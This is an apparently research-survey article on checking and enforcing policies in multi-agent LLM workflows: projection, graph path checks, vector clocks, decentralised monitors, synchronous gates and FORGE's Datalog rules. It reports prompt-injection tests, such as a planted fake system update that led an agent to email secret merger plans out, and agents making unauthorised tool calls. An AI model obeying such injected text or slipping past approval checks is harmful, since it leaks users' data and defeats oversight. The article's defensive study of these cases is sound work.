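Planner:                      write a plan, decide whether it needs review
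if it needs review  (owner: Planner)
    Planner → Reviewer:       plan
    Reviewer:                 write a critique
    Reviewer → Orchestrator:  critique
else
    Planner:                  record that there was no review
Planner → Executor:           plan
Executor:                     carry out the plan
Executor → Orchestrator:      result
Orchestrator:                 write a summary
```

ZipperGen turns the workflow into a separate program for each participant, a process called projection. Each program keeps only the steps that involve its participant, so the message from the Planner to the Executor becomes a "send" in the Planner's program and a "receive" in the Executor's.

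The branch needs something extra, because only the Planner knows whether there will be a review. The Executor may finish before the Reviewer has even opened the plan. If the result reaches the Orchestrator first, the Orchestrator can't tell whether to wait for a critique. The projection therefore adds a control message from the owner of a branch to every other participant in it. The Orchestrator's program becomes:

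```
receive the Planner's decision          (added by the projection)
if there is a review: receive the critique from the Reviewer
receive the result from the Executor
write a summary
```

Bollig and colleagues prove that the complete runs of these programs, ignoring control messages, are exactly the runs that the workflow describes. They also prove that the programs cannot deadlock, meaning that from any point in a run, all of them can still finish. The proof assistant Lean checked both proofs. The proofs assume that every loop ends, and they don't guarantee that a model will answer, so one call that never returns can still hold up a run.

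The first result is useful for path policies. If a workflow puts a tool call after a person's approval, with a message linking the two, the separate programs will keep that order. The message is necessary because a step can come later in the text of a workflow without having to wait for an earlier one. In the example above, the Planner sends the plan to the Executor without waiting for the Reviewer, so the Executor may carry out a bad plan before the Reviewer has read it. Bollig and colleagues intended this, and the critique affects only the summary. A company that wanted the review to come first would have the Reviewer pass the plan to the Executor.

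### Workflows that a model writes during the run

ZipperGen also has a planning mode for tasks whose steps nobody knows in advance:

1. The programmer names some workers and lists the actions they may use, with the type of each input and output.
2. During the run, a model receives the task, the input values and these lists, and writes a workflow.
3. ZipperGen checks the workflow's syntax and types, whether each value is available to the worker that uses it, and whether the workflow returns a result.
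4. If the workflow passes, ZipperGen projects it and runs it.

By default, the model can only put the listed actions in a fixed order. It can use branches, loops or new actions only if the programmer explicitly allows them.

The proof of deadlock-freedom covers every well-typed workflow, including those that a model writes. A model that wrote the separate programs directly would have to match every "send" with a "receive" in every branch, and a single mistake could leave two agents waiting for each other.

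Bollig and colleagues tested the planning mode on an arithmetic problem. A model had to split the calculation of (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − *x*) among three calculator workers. When *x* = 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the result of the whole expression as 0 in that case. Each model had ten runs, five with *x* = 2 and five with *x* = 3. After a rejection, the model received the error message and could try again, up to eight attempts in all.

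| Model | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these are older models, and current ones would probably write valid workflows more often. The gap between the last two columns is more informative because it shows how often accepted workflows gave a wrong result. In those workflows, the model had set only the division to 0, which made the total −10. The checks accepted them because they were well formed and ran without deadlock.

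The same checks would accept a workflow that reads customer data and then emails a summary to a supplier, as long as both actions were on the list. To catch that, a company needs a check that compares workflows with its policies.

### Searching the graph for forbidden paths

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks a workflow against policies before it runs. The tool extracts a graph from programs written in one of four agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and each edge is a possible transition between steps.

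Six of Agentproof's checks concern the graph's structure, such as whether every step can lead to an exit. An optional check looks for paths that bypass human approval. It removes all human steps from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, Agentproof prints the path.

To check a temporal rule, Agentproof builds a finite automaton and explores every reachable combination of a step in the graph and an automaton state. If any combination contains the automaton's "violated" state, the workflow can break the rule. In one workflow, this search found a path where an email was drafted but no human reviewed it afterward. Ten random runs had missed this path.

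Xavier and colleagues applied the tool to 18 small workflows that they had written themselves, deliberately including typical mistakes. Five had structural defects, such as a draft email that no step ever sent, and ten had no human step. Because of how the workflows were made, these figures don't show how common such faults are. Some of the ten also did low-risk work that arguably needs no human step.

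The rule language has no operators for the past, which weakens at least one of the 15 sample policies. The deployment policy requires an approval to follow each deployment, but its automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a single deployment that is never approved passes. The search without human steps is the better way to check that approval comes before deployment.

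That search depends on recognising human steps correctly. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so it misses an approval step called "manager sign-off". It could presumably also mistake a model call named "humanize_text" for a human step.

The search covers paths that may never occur, so it can raise false alarms. It also follows one edge at a time, so if a workflow splits into two parallel branches, it explores each one separately and won't find a violation that needs an event from both, such as a database query in one and an email in the other.

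Xavier and colleagues note that their guarantees no longer hold if the graph changes during a run, unless the tool checks the new graph. ZipperGen's planning mode would be a good place for this check, because a generated workflow is complete before it starts. Agentproof has no extractor for ZipperGen, so someone would have to write one.

Even a perfect check of this kind would show only which steps can follow which. It could not predict the result of a test, or whether a message will arrive before or after another agent acts.

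### A merge with a failure report on the way

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen to decisions that depend on the messages an agent has received. The main example is a coding workflow with four agents. A TestRunner tests a patch, a Security agent scans it, an Orchestrator proposes merging it into the main code, and a Committer decides whether to merge. The TestRunner and the Security agent can send updates after their first reports.

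Suppose the required tests pass and the Committer receives the result. A later check then fails, but the Committer has to decide on the Orchestrator's proposal before the report of the failure arrives.

A monitor that read one log in order of sending would find the failure before the decision and would want to block the merge. The Committer can't act on that verdict, because it has not received the report. Bollig therefore defines policies over the decision's causal past, the events that could have influenced it through messages:

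| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| *e* happens before *f* | A chain of messages and of successive events on the same agent leads from *e* to *f* |
| latest visible event of agent *A* at *e* | The last of *A*'s events that happens before *e*, or *e* itself if *e* belongs to *A* |
| @*A*(*p*) | *p* is true at the latest visible event of *A* |
| *p* since *q* | The usual "since", applied only to the events of one agent |

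The Committer may merge if this condition, called a guard, is true:

```
@TestRunner:  its candidate is the proposed one, and
              (status ≠ failed) since (status = passed)
@Security:    its candidate is the proposed one, and
              (status ≠ critical) since (status = cleared)
```

Comparing candidates stops the Committer from accepting a test result for an earlier version of the patch. If the guard is false, the workflow takes another branch, such as running the tests again or asking a person. The same kind of guard would have stopped the deployer from releasing v2 without hearing from the tester. It would have worked regardless of the order shown in the log, because none of the tester's events were visible to the deployer.

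The logic develops an idea from *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004), which used past-time formulas to describe a run from the viewpoint of one process, including the information it has about the others. The monitors in that paper detected violations, whereas Bollig's guards determine what the workflow does next. In both of Bollig's "since" conditions, the operator follows the events of a single agent. *Predictive Semantics for Past-CTL Runtime Monitors* (2022) uses a related logic that also has operators for following messages from one device to another.

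### Running the clocks

Each agent needs a way to know which events of the others are visible to it. ZipperGen uses vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern introduced in the late 1980s. An agent's vector clock has one number for every agent, giving how many of that agent's events are visible. The update rules are:

1. At each of its own events, an agent adds 1 to its own number.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches its clock.
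3. When it receives a message, it first takes the larger of the two numbers for each agent, then applies rule 1.

Every message also carries the sender's latest information about each agent, namely the truth value of every part of every guard and the variables that the guards compare. The receiver copies the information about an agent only if the message's clock is ahead for that agent. ZipperGen attaches all this itself, so a language model cannot leave it out.

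Here is the merge example without the Security agent. The clock's entries are for the Orchestrator, the TestRunner and the Committer, in that order. The last column shows what the agent at that step has stored for the TestRunner's condition, "passed, and no failure since".

| Step | Event | Clock afterwards | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator sends v2 to TestRunner | (1, 0, 0) | none |
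| 2 | TestRunner receives v2 | (1, 1, 0) | false |
| 3 | TestRunner: required tests pass | (1, 2, 0) | true |
| 4 | TestRunner sends the result to Committer | (1, 3, 0) | true |
| 5 | Committer receives the result | (1, 3, 1) | true |
| 6 | TestRunner: a later check fails | (1, 4, 0) | false |
| 7 | TestRunner sends a failure report to Committer | (1, 5, 0) | false |
| 8 | Orchestrator sends the merge proposal for v2 | (2, 0, 0) | none |
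| 9 | Committer receives the proposal | (2, 3, 2) | true |
| 10 | Committer decides | (2, 3, 3) | true |

At step 9, the Committer combines its clock (1, 3, 1) with the message's clock (2, 0, 0) to get (2, 3, 1), then counts the new event. When it decides, its number for the TestRunner is 3, so the latest TestRunner event it can see is the third, when the TestRunner sent the result at step 4. The condition was true at that point and the candidate was v2, so the Committer merges.

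If the failure report had arrived between steps 9 and 10, its clock entry for the TestRunner would have been ahead, at 5 against 3, so the Committer would have copied the value "false" and rejected the merge.

The information can also arrive indirectly. Suppose the TestRunner had sent the failure report to the Orchestrator instead, and the Orchestrator had received it before sending the proposal. The proposal would then have carried the clock (3, 5, 0) and the value "false", even if its text did not mention the tests. If an older message with the passing result then reached the Committer, that message's clock would show only 3 for the TestRunner, so the Committer would keep the newer value. A simpler monitor that used the last report received would have merged.

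A single counter would not be enough. *Inductive diagrams for causal reasoning* (2023) explains that the original logical clock, which Leslie Lamport proposed in 1978, reduces the partial order of events to whole numbers. In this run, it would number the failed check 5 and the decision 7, as if the failure came first. The vector clocks show that the two events are concurrent, because the failed check is the TestRunner's fourth event but the decision's clock counts only three TestRunner events, and the failed check's clock counts no Committer events.

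Bollig proves that the stored values are always right. In every run, the value that an agent computes at an event for any formula in the guards is true exactly when that formula is true there under its definition. The proof goes through the events in an order that respects happens-before, and its main step is the case where an agent receives a message. The TestRunner events that the Committer knows about are always the first few in the TestRunner's own order, and so are those that a sender knows about. The longer list therefore contains the shorter, and taking the larger number loses nothing. Lean checked this proof too.

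The theorem is about the algorithm, so it doesn't rule out bugs in the Python code. It also doesn't guarantee that the recorded status is correct. If a language model summarises the test output and records a failure as a pass, the guard will be true.

Someone also has to write the guard correctly. A simpler guard, "the tests passed at some earlier event", would still be true after a visible failure. A guard that didn't compare candidates would let a result for v1 authorise a merge of v2. Bollig lists generating guards from ordinary-language descriptions as future work.

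### When the decision is already out of date

In the example, the guard worked as designed, but the Committer still merged code that had failed a check. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) calls this kind of fault stale generation. It can occur with only two agents and one shared value. One agent reads the value, the other overwrites it while the first is still generating its answer, and the first then acts on the old value.

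Bollig answers that the guard expresses a weaker policy than the objection assumes. It allows a merge once the required tests have passed, unless the Committer can see a later failure. A policy requiring that no check has failed anywhere needs extra synchronisation, meaning messages that make one agent wait for another.

A better logic would not remove this limit on what an agent can know. *Practical Distributed Control Synthesis* (2011) gives a small example with two processes that never communicate. The left process may act only when the right one has no higher-priority action available. The left process can't determine this from its own state, so it can't enforce the priority alone. A central monitor would face the same difficulty with the merge. Even if it received the failure report early, it could stop the Committer only if the Committer had to wait for its permission, which is a form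 of synchronisation.

The workflow could have the TestRunner record a "finished" event when it has completed all its checks on a candidate, and the guard could also require that event to be visible. Once it is, all of the TestRunner's earlier events are visible too, so the Committer cannot miss a failure. But every merge would have to wait for the slowest check, and a TestRunner that stopped responding would block merges until someone intervened.

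Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the action. A team can usually undo a merge when the failure report arrives a few minutes later. It can't take back an email with customer data, so a guard on such an email should wait for every agent whose work could still change the guard's decision.

### A fixed list of participants

Causal Past Logic assumes a finite set of agents that does not change during a run. Each clock has one entry per agent, and a guard refers to agents by name. Bollig defines a shorthand for "some visible event satisfied *p*", but it stands for a list that covers each agent in turn. The set of formulas is also fixed, because each message carries the values of all of them.

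The payment run from earlier doesn't fit this model because the reviewer creates one verifier for each suspected fault. A programmer who wants a guard such as "no verifier has read customer data" therefore cannot list the verifiers in advance. If the number of verifiers is capped, the programmer could declare that many at the start and leave most of them idle. With Claude Code's limit of 1,000 agents per workflow, every message would then carry a clock with about 1,000 entries, most of them zero.

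The limit also applies in ZipperGen's planning mode. The model decides during the run which worker does what, but the programmer has already named the workers. Each generated workflow also runs in a separate scope, so it cannot use the calling workflow's agents or variables, and it passes back only a return value.

Bollig does not discuss how guards would work with planning. Guards inside a generated workflow look feasible, because the workflow's text is complete before it starts and ZipperGen could collect the formulas at that point. Guards in the outer workflow are harder. Suppose the main agent has a model plan the payment review, and one of the workers in the generated workflow queries the customer database. In the outer workflow, the whole review appears as a single action of the main agent, which returned a summary. A guard on the later email therefore cannot refer to the worker that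 made the query, and it would not detect that customer data was read.

The programmer has two cautious ways around this. One is to leave the database tool off that planner's list of actions and prevent the planner from defining new ones. This restriction holds for every workflow the model could write, but it would stop the verifier from checking the totals against real payments. The other is to have the outer workflow record that the main agent holds customer data whenever it calls a planner whose list includes the tool. This would block the email even if no worker had used the database. A guard that tracked the actual query would need clocks that gain an entry for each new agent, and a formula that applies to agents that did not exist when the programmer wrote it.

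## Monitors created along with the processes they watch

If nobody can list the agents in advance, a monitoring system can start a new monitor whenever a new agent appears. *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)* (Aceto, Attard and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm, RIARC, that does this for programs written in Erlang. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory, send each other messages and can create further processes. RIARC adds monitors as processes appear and removes them when they are no longer needed.

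Many monitoring tools for distributed systems assume a fixed number of components, so what each monitor watches is set from the start. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) describes a more general scheme, but even this has a setup phase that creates the monitors and attaches them to a given set of components before monitoring begins. In the payment run, that phase would come before the reviewer had decided how many verifiers to create.

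### Complete and in the right order

The main example in Aceto and colleagues has three processes:

```
P:   creates Q              sends Q a message    exits
Q:   receives the message   creates R            exits
R:   no events yet
```

A trace is sound for a process if it contains everything the process has done so far (completeness) and lists those events in the order they happened at that process (consistency). For example, a trace that omits P's message is incomplete, and one that shows Q exiting before it creates R is inconsistent. A monitor that reads either trace may give a wrong verdict, even if the rule is well written.

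Soundness does not determine the order of events at different processes. A single monitor for all three processes could receive any of four traces, because P's exit can come before, between or after Q's three events.

### Splitting off a monitor

Erlang's runtime can report what a process does without changes to the process's code. RIARC collects these reports with tracers, small programs that each keep a buffer of events for one monitor. A new process inherits its parent's tracer, so all of its events are recorded. To give the new process its own monitor, RIARC has to start a second tracer and move the process to it while the process keeps running.

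Suppose P's tracer is slow. By the time it reads that P created Q, Q has already received the message and created R, and the reports of both events are in the tracer's buffer. The new tracer takes over just before Q exits, so Q's monitor would receive only the exit event. If P's tracer simply passed on the two earlier events, they might arrive after the exit, and Q would appear to create R after exiting.

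RIARC avoids both errors by making the new tracer deal with forwarded events first. The new tracer also sends the old one a detach request, which works as a marker for the end of the forwarded events:

| Step | P's tracer | Q's tracer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads "P creates Q", starts Q's tracer and notes that Q's events belong there | takes over Q and sends a detach request |
| 2 | handles "P sends a message" itself | collects "Q exits" and holds it |
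| 3 | forwards "Q receives the message" | analyses it |
| 4 | forwards "Q creates R" and notes that R's events go the same way | analyses it and starts a tracer for R |
| 5 | reaches the detach request and returns it | receives the request and turns to the events it has held |
| 6 | handles "P exits" | analyses "Q exits" |

The takeover in step 1 waits until all of Q's earlier events have reached the old tracer. The detach request therefore comes after them in the buffer, and when P's tracer reaches the request, it has no events left to forward for Q.

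P's tracer also traced R at first. It forwards any early events from R to Q's tracer, which forwards them to R's tracer. Each tracer stores only the next hop for a process's events, as an internet router does, so no tracer needs the layout of the whole system. R's tracer sends its own detach request to P's tracer. The reply takes the same two hops as the events, so it cannot overtake them, and each tracer on the way deletes its entry for R.

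### Removing and sharing monitors

A tracer ends only when it has no processes left to trace and no forwarding entries left. In the example, P's tracer may still have to forward events from R after P exits.

The user lists the functions whose processes should get their own monitor, and any other process stays with its parent's tracer. An agent platform could list kinds of agent instead, for example giving every verifier its own monitor and leaving minor helpers to the monitor of the agent that created them. The list would also cover verifiers created after it was written.

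### Inline, centralised and decentralised monitoring

RIARC is one of three common arrangements:

| | Inline | Centralised | Decentralised, as in RIARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where checking happens | in code added to each component | in one monitor that receives every event | in separate monitors, each for one component or a group |
| A new component | brings its monitor with it | reports to the same monitor | gets a monitor or joins its parent's |
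| A slow monitor | delays its component | builds up a backlog for the whole system | builds up a backlog for its own group |
| Closed-source components | cannot be monitored | can be monitored if the runtime reports events | can be monitored if the runtime reports events |

Inline monitoring handles growth without forwarding, but a faulty monitor can break the component it runs in. A central monitor is simpler, but it ran out of memory and crashed in load tests by Aceto and colleagues.

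Separate monitors have a more basic drawback for path policies. In the payment run, no single monitor would see both verifier 2's database query and the main agent's email. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about a harmful task that one agent divides among several sub-agents. It suggests watching the agent that assigns the work, because that agent's trace contains every request. This would not be enough in the payment run, because the reviewer, not the main agent, created verifier 2.

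RIARC could put all the agents under one monitor, but this would lose the advantages of decentralisation. The monitor would also need more than sound traces, because soundness does not establish whether the query or a person's approval came first.

A newer Erlang tool, ACTORCHESTRA, links events across processes. *In Perfect Harmony* (Mikytiv, Toninho and Ferreira, 2026) describes how the tool rewrites a program at compile time so that calls between processes pass through a central "conductor", which attaches the same token to every message in a chain of calls. In the paper's simplest example, one process adds 10 to a client's number and another doubles the result. With the tokens, a monitor can check the final answer against the original number. Mikytiv and colleagues could not express this check in detectEr, an earlier Erlang tool, because detectEr watches one process at a time.

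ACTORCHESTRA works only where every request gets a response, and the conductor could become a bottleneck. Its rules also identify processes by program module, so they could not distinguish verifier 1 from verifier 2 if both ran the same code.

### Testing every order of events

Aceto and colleagues tested RIARC but did not prove it correct. An ordinary test under heavy load covers only the orders of events that happen to occur, and a fault in the handover might appear only in an unusual order. They therefore built an engine that replays recorded events in a chosen order, and used it to generate every valid order for a small selection of systems.

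The tests combined each order with different groupings, such as one tracer per process, P and Q together, or all three together. Special monitors checked that each tracer delivered the expected events in the expected sequence. As it ran, the program also checked that its own rules held, for example that no tracer ends while it still has a process to trace. RIARC passed these tests.

The engine controlled the order of the system's events but not the timing of the tracers, so a rare sequence of steps among the tracers may have gone untested. Concuerror, a tool that explores such sequences systematically, did not work with Erlang's tracing.

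The algorithm also assumes that the network does not lose, duplicate or corrupt messages, that messages from one process to another arrive in the order sent, and that no component behaves maliciously. An agent that follows injected instructions does not necessarily break the last assumption, provided that the harness still reports its actions accurately, but a compromised harness would.

A tracer must receive the creation event for a process before any other event from that process. If P creates Q and an event from Q arrives first, P's tracer has no forwarding entry for Q and gives the event to P's monitor. Erlang's runtime guarantees the right order for creation events. For recorded runs, the replay engine restores this order from the parent and child identifiers.

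### From reporting to stopping

RIARC's monitors detect an event only after it has happened, so they can report a forbidden email but not stop it. Holding events back to put them in the right order delays the report further.

*Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Rowicki, Francalanza and Scalas, 2025) instead places monitors in the path of the messages. Its tool, DDMon, detects deadlocks, in which services wait for each other in a circle. When a program starts a service through DDMon, the tool gives out the address of a new monitor and keeps the service's address private, so every message passes through the monitor. The monitors of waiting services send each other probes. If a probe returns to the monitor that sent it while that monitor's service is still waiting, there is a deadlock.

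Rowicki and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to show that this method gives no false alarms and misses no deadlocks. They also found that it can give false alarms if the monitors only receive notices of messages, as RIARC's do, because a notice can be out of date when it arrives. A sound trace is enough to check a rule about one process's past, but not to determine what several processes are doing now.

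DDMon forwards every message, but a monitor in that position could also refuse one. A synchronous gate does this by holding an action until the monitor has answered. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, presents AgenticRV, which adds such gates to agent systems, and proves that a gate keeps all completed actions within a safety rule under four conditions:

1. Every action that the rule covers passes through the gate.
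2. The system checks and carries out these actions one at a time, so the history cannot change between the check and the action.
3. The gate rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, actually blocks the action.

A gate built on RIARC would also have to wait until Q's tracer has processed the events forwarded to it. Until then, the tracer's assessment of Q's next action could leave out something Q has just done.

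A rejected attempt can also make a gate refuse later requests that it should allow. Suppose a monitor checks the rule "no agent ever requests an unapproved email", and the gate blocks an agent's request for one. The request still happened, so the verdict stays "violated", and a gate that blocks on that verdict would then refuse approved emails as well. Ferrando recommends that the gate judge each request against the actions that were completed, while a separate monitor records the attempts. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would be risky, since it could erase the record that someone had withdrawn an approval.

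### What an agent platform would have to expose

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of RIARC on language-model agents. To use it, a company would need an agent platform that provides:

- a notice of each new agent, with its kind and the identifiers of parent and child, before any event from the new agent
- the acting agent's identifier on every event
- a notice when an agent ends, including when it crashes
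- a way to redirect a running agent's events to another tracer, with confirmation that the earlier ones have arrived

Existing tools supply some of this. *A^2E* (2026), a system for auditing agents, records runs in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used tracing standard. Each operation becomes a "span" with a start time, an end time and a link to its parent, which is enough to reconstruct which agent called which. But OpenTelemetry normally exports a span only when it ends, so the record of a delegation arrives after the records of what the sub-agent did. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) likewise adds a sub-agent's trace to its parent's only after the sub-agent finishes or fails. Either is good enough for an audit afterwards, but RIARC would need a separate notice when a delegation starts.

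Identifiers also differ between platforms. *AgentTriage* (2026), which diagnoses security failures in recorded runs, takes a tool call's identifier from a different place in each of the agent systems Goose, LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework. If an event's parent is missing, it leaves the gap visible instead of inferring the parent from the order of events.

Ferrando tested a gate that lacked this information. In a scripted workflow, a LangGraph program got approval for a particular incident and then sent a report through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The gate should have refused six of the eight reports.

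| What the approval monitor received | Forbidden reports sent | Permitted reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
| events from LangGraph and MCP, with the incident's identifier | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| the same events without the identifier | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| MCP events only | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Without the identifier, the monitor allowed a report on one incident after approval for a different one. When it received only MCP events, it had no record of the approvals. The test was small and no language model chose the actions, but the same confusion could arise between two verifiers.

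AgenticRV does not automatically separate tasks that run at the same time, so developers would have to add the growing set of monitors that RIARC provides. It can hold a message sent to an agent on someone else's platform, but it can't detect which agents that agent creates.

A platform could avoid much of RIARC's complexity by starting each new agent in a paused state until its monitor is ready. RIARC does this for the first process in a system but not for later ones, to avoid blocking a running program. An agent usually waits seconds for its first response from a model, so a short pause would probably go unnoticed. RIARC's forwarding would still be useful on platforms that report events but can't start new agents paused.

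## Policies over everything that influenced an action

A system can keep one graph of the whole run and, before each action, check everything in the graph that could have led to it. This lets the system connect verifier 2's database query with the main agent's email, which separate monitors for each agent cannot do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which checks actions this way for agents built in several existing frameworks.

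### The event graph

FORGE adds code at the points where a framework calls a language model, runs a tool or passes a message between agents. This code records each new event and draws edges to it from the earlier events it used:

| New event | Edges come from |
|---|---|
| a model's response | every message in the history the model received |
| a tool's result | the message that requested the call, and any messages the tool read |
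| a message to another agent | the incoming message that led to it |

The backward slice of an action is the set of events that happen before it, meaning those connected to the action by a chain of edges leading to it. When the deployer released v2 without hearing from the tester, the slice of the deployment contained no passed test, regardless of the order of events in the merged log.

Unlike a vector clock, the graph needs no list of participants. An agent created in the middle of a run just adds more events.

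### Deriving a denial

FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules over facts. The main example in Palumbo and colleagues is an email influenced by both an untrusted vendor document and a secret file. A simple run of this kind could have six events:

```
v1  user asks about a vendor
v2  agent requests the vendor's document
v3  the document arrives                        (untrusted)
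v4  agent requests an internal file
v5  the file's contents arrive                  (secret)
v6  agent proposes an email to an outside address
```

FORGE turns them into facts. The list below leaves out edges that a chain of other edges already implies.

```
UntrustedInput(v3)     SensitiveInput(v5)     ExternalSend(v6)
DependsOn(v2, v1)      DependsOn(v3, v2)      DependsOn(v4, v3)
DependsOn(v5, v4)      DependsOn(v6, v5)
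```

The policy has five rules, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e)    :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)    :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e)  :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)       :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The engine applies all the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions and repeats:

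| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tainted(v3), HasSecret(v5) |
| 2 | Tainted(v4), HasSecret(v6) |
| 3 | Tainted(v5) |
| 4 | Tainted(v6) |
| 5 | Deny(v6) |
| 6 | none, so the engine stops |

FORGE then blocks the email and tells the agent why.

The second and fourth rules are recursive, meaning they apply to their own conclusions, so they can follow a chain of any length. First-order temporal logic cannot do this in general. In the payment run, the rules would carry `HasSecret` from verifier 2's query through both summaries to the main agent's email. Rewording the data would not remove the label, because the edges record what each model read rather than which words it copied.

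Evaluation always stops because the rules can only combine values that already appear in the facts. Six events and three conclusions (`Tainted`, `HasSecret` and `Deny`) allow at most 18 derived facts, and every round except the last adds at least one. For a fixed policy, evaluation time grows polynomially with the number of facts. The engine also evaluates rules over only a finite past, so it avoids the questions about possible futures that made first-order monitoring undecidable.

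A rule may apply "not" to a conclusion only if the engine can finish computing that conclusion first. This excludes rules such as "deny an action if it is not denied", which have no consistent answer. Some FORGE policies also call functions, for example to look up a file's security level. Evaluation still finishes as long as no recursive rule can keep passing a function's results back into that function.

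A policy can contain rules for allowing actions as well as denying them:

| The engine derives | Decision |
|---|---|
| Deny, with or without Allow | block the action |
| Allow only | carry it out |
| neither | apply the default |

A broad permission therefore cannot cancel a specific prohibition. A policy made up only of Allow rules needs to deny by default, because otherwise it blocks nothing. The email policy above has only a Deny rule, so it needs to permit by default, or the agent could do nothing.

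Datalog has no built-in support for time, so a policy author who wants approvals to expire after 30 minutes has to write the timestamp comparison into the rule. Metric temporal logic can express the same limit with one operator.

### Tests with leaks, approvals and customer service

In the simplest test, a GPT-4.1 mini agent had an email tool and files at four levels of secrecy. A user asked about a company's conflicts of interest, and the file on that company contained a fake system update with instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. When the only safeguard was a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in 5 of 5 trials. With FORGE, 0 of 5 attacks succeeded under each of three policy settings, and the agent completed a harmless email task every time.

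Two of the settings used a traditional rule for classified data, under which an agent may read only files at or below its clearance and write only to recipients at or above it. This is a component policy, since it only compares levels. Under it, an agent cleared for top secret could not email even an unclassified summary to a colleague with a lower clearance. The third setting, which used rules like those in the email example, allowed every read and blocked all six attempts to email the outside address. The test used one attack on a small, older model, so the failure of the prompt is weak evidence about current models.

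MALADE tests a policy that depends on which agent received an approval. Its five kinds of agent work together to assess whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. One, FDAHandler, looks up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. The policy requires each new instance of FDAHandler to get a supervisor's approval through a tool before its first lookup, even if an earlier instance was approved.

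Palumbo and colleagues ran 15 trials with GPT-4.1, five for each of three medical questions. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised lookups. With FORGE, they attempted 40, and it blocked them all. After each block, the agent read the explanation, obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The test shows that FORGE enforces the order of steps. It doesn't show that the supervisor would have stopped a harmful request, because the explanation included an instruction to keep requesting approval until the agent succeeded.

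Another test used τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark with 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. Three models attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, making 1,968 trials per condition. Both groups had the company's written policy in the prompt. Each cell gives the share of successful trials without FORGE and then with it:

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% |
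| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 82.9% → 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% → 81.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |

The airline gain came from cases where FORGE intervened. Average success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% for combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one action, and stayed at 84.8% for the rest. For example, an agent that tried to cancel an ineligible ticket learned why the call had failed and could still handle the request properly.

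The benchmark's score does not fully measure compliance. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up product information before identifying the customer, and 13 of these trials still received full marks.

A demonstration in Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, makes more use of the graph. The policy allows the agent to publish code only after security scans have covered every recent edit. In simplified form, where `Reaches(e, s)` means that a chain of edges leads from *e* to *s*, the rules are:

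```
Covered(e)  :- Edit(e), PassedScan(s), Reaches(e, s).
Deny(a)     :- Publish(a), Edit(e), not Covered(e).
```

A scan that ran before the edit doesn't count, because no chain leads from the edit to the scan. In the demonstration, the agent wrote a search function that an attacker could use to run database commands. FORGE blocked publication, and the agent ran the scan, which found the fault. The agent repaired the code and published it after the scans passed.

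### The work that enforcement blocks

AgentDojo hides instructions in text that the agent reads. FORGE stopped most of these attacks, but it also blocked a good deal of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo. The stricter one comes from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which uses it in a system called FIDES. The policy labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. Once an agent's context contains untrusted text, the policy refuses every consequential action, such as a payment. It also restricts who may receive confidential data.

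The other policy, which Palumbo and colleagues call the provenance policy, checks where the details of an action came from:

- If untrusted text may have influenced a message, its destination must come from the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source.
- The user must have asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion.
- The target must be one that the user named, one in the operator's records, or one that fits the user's description.

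Suppose a user asks an agent to read an untrusted web page and email a summary to Alice, whose address is in the request. The FIDES policy blocks the email. The provenance policy allows it, but would block an email to an address that appears only on the web page. The provenance policy doesn't check whether the page changed the content of the email to Alice.

Policies need extra care when the user describes a target instead of naming it. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. But after the deletion, a new listing has a new largest file, which the agent could then delete too. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that denies the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing in the context.

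They tested GPT-4o in five rounds, each with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs. In every row below, the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
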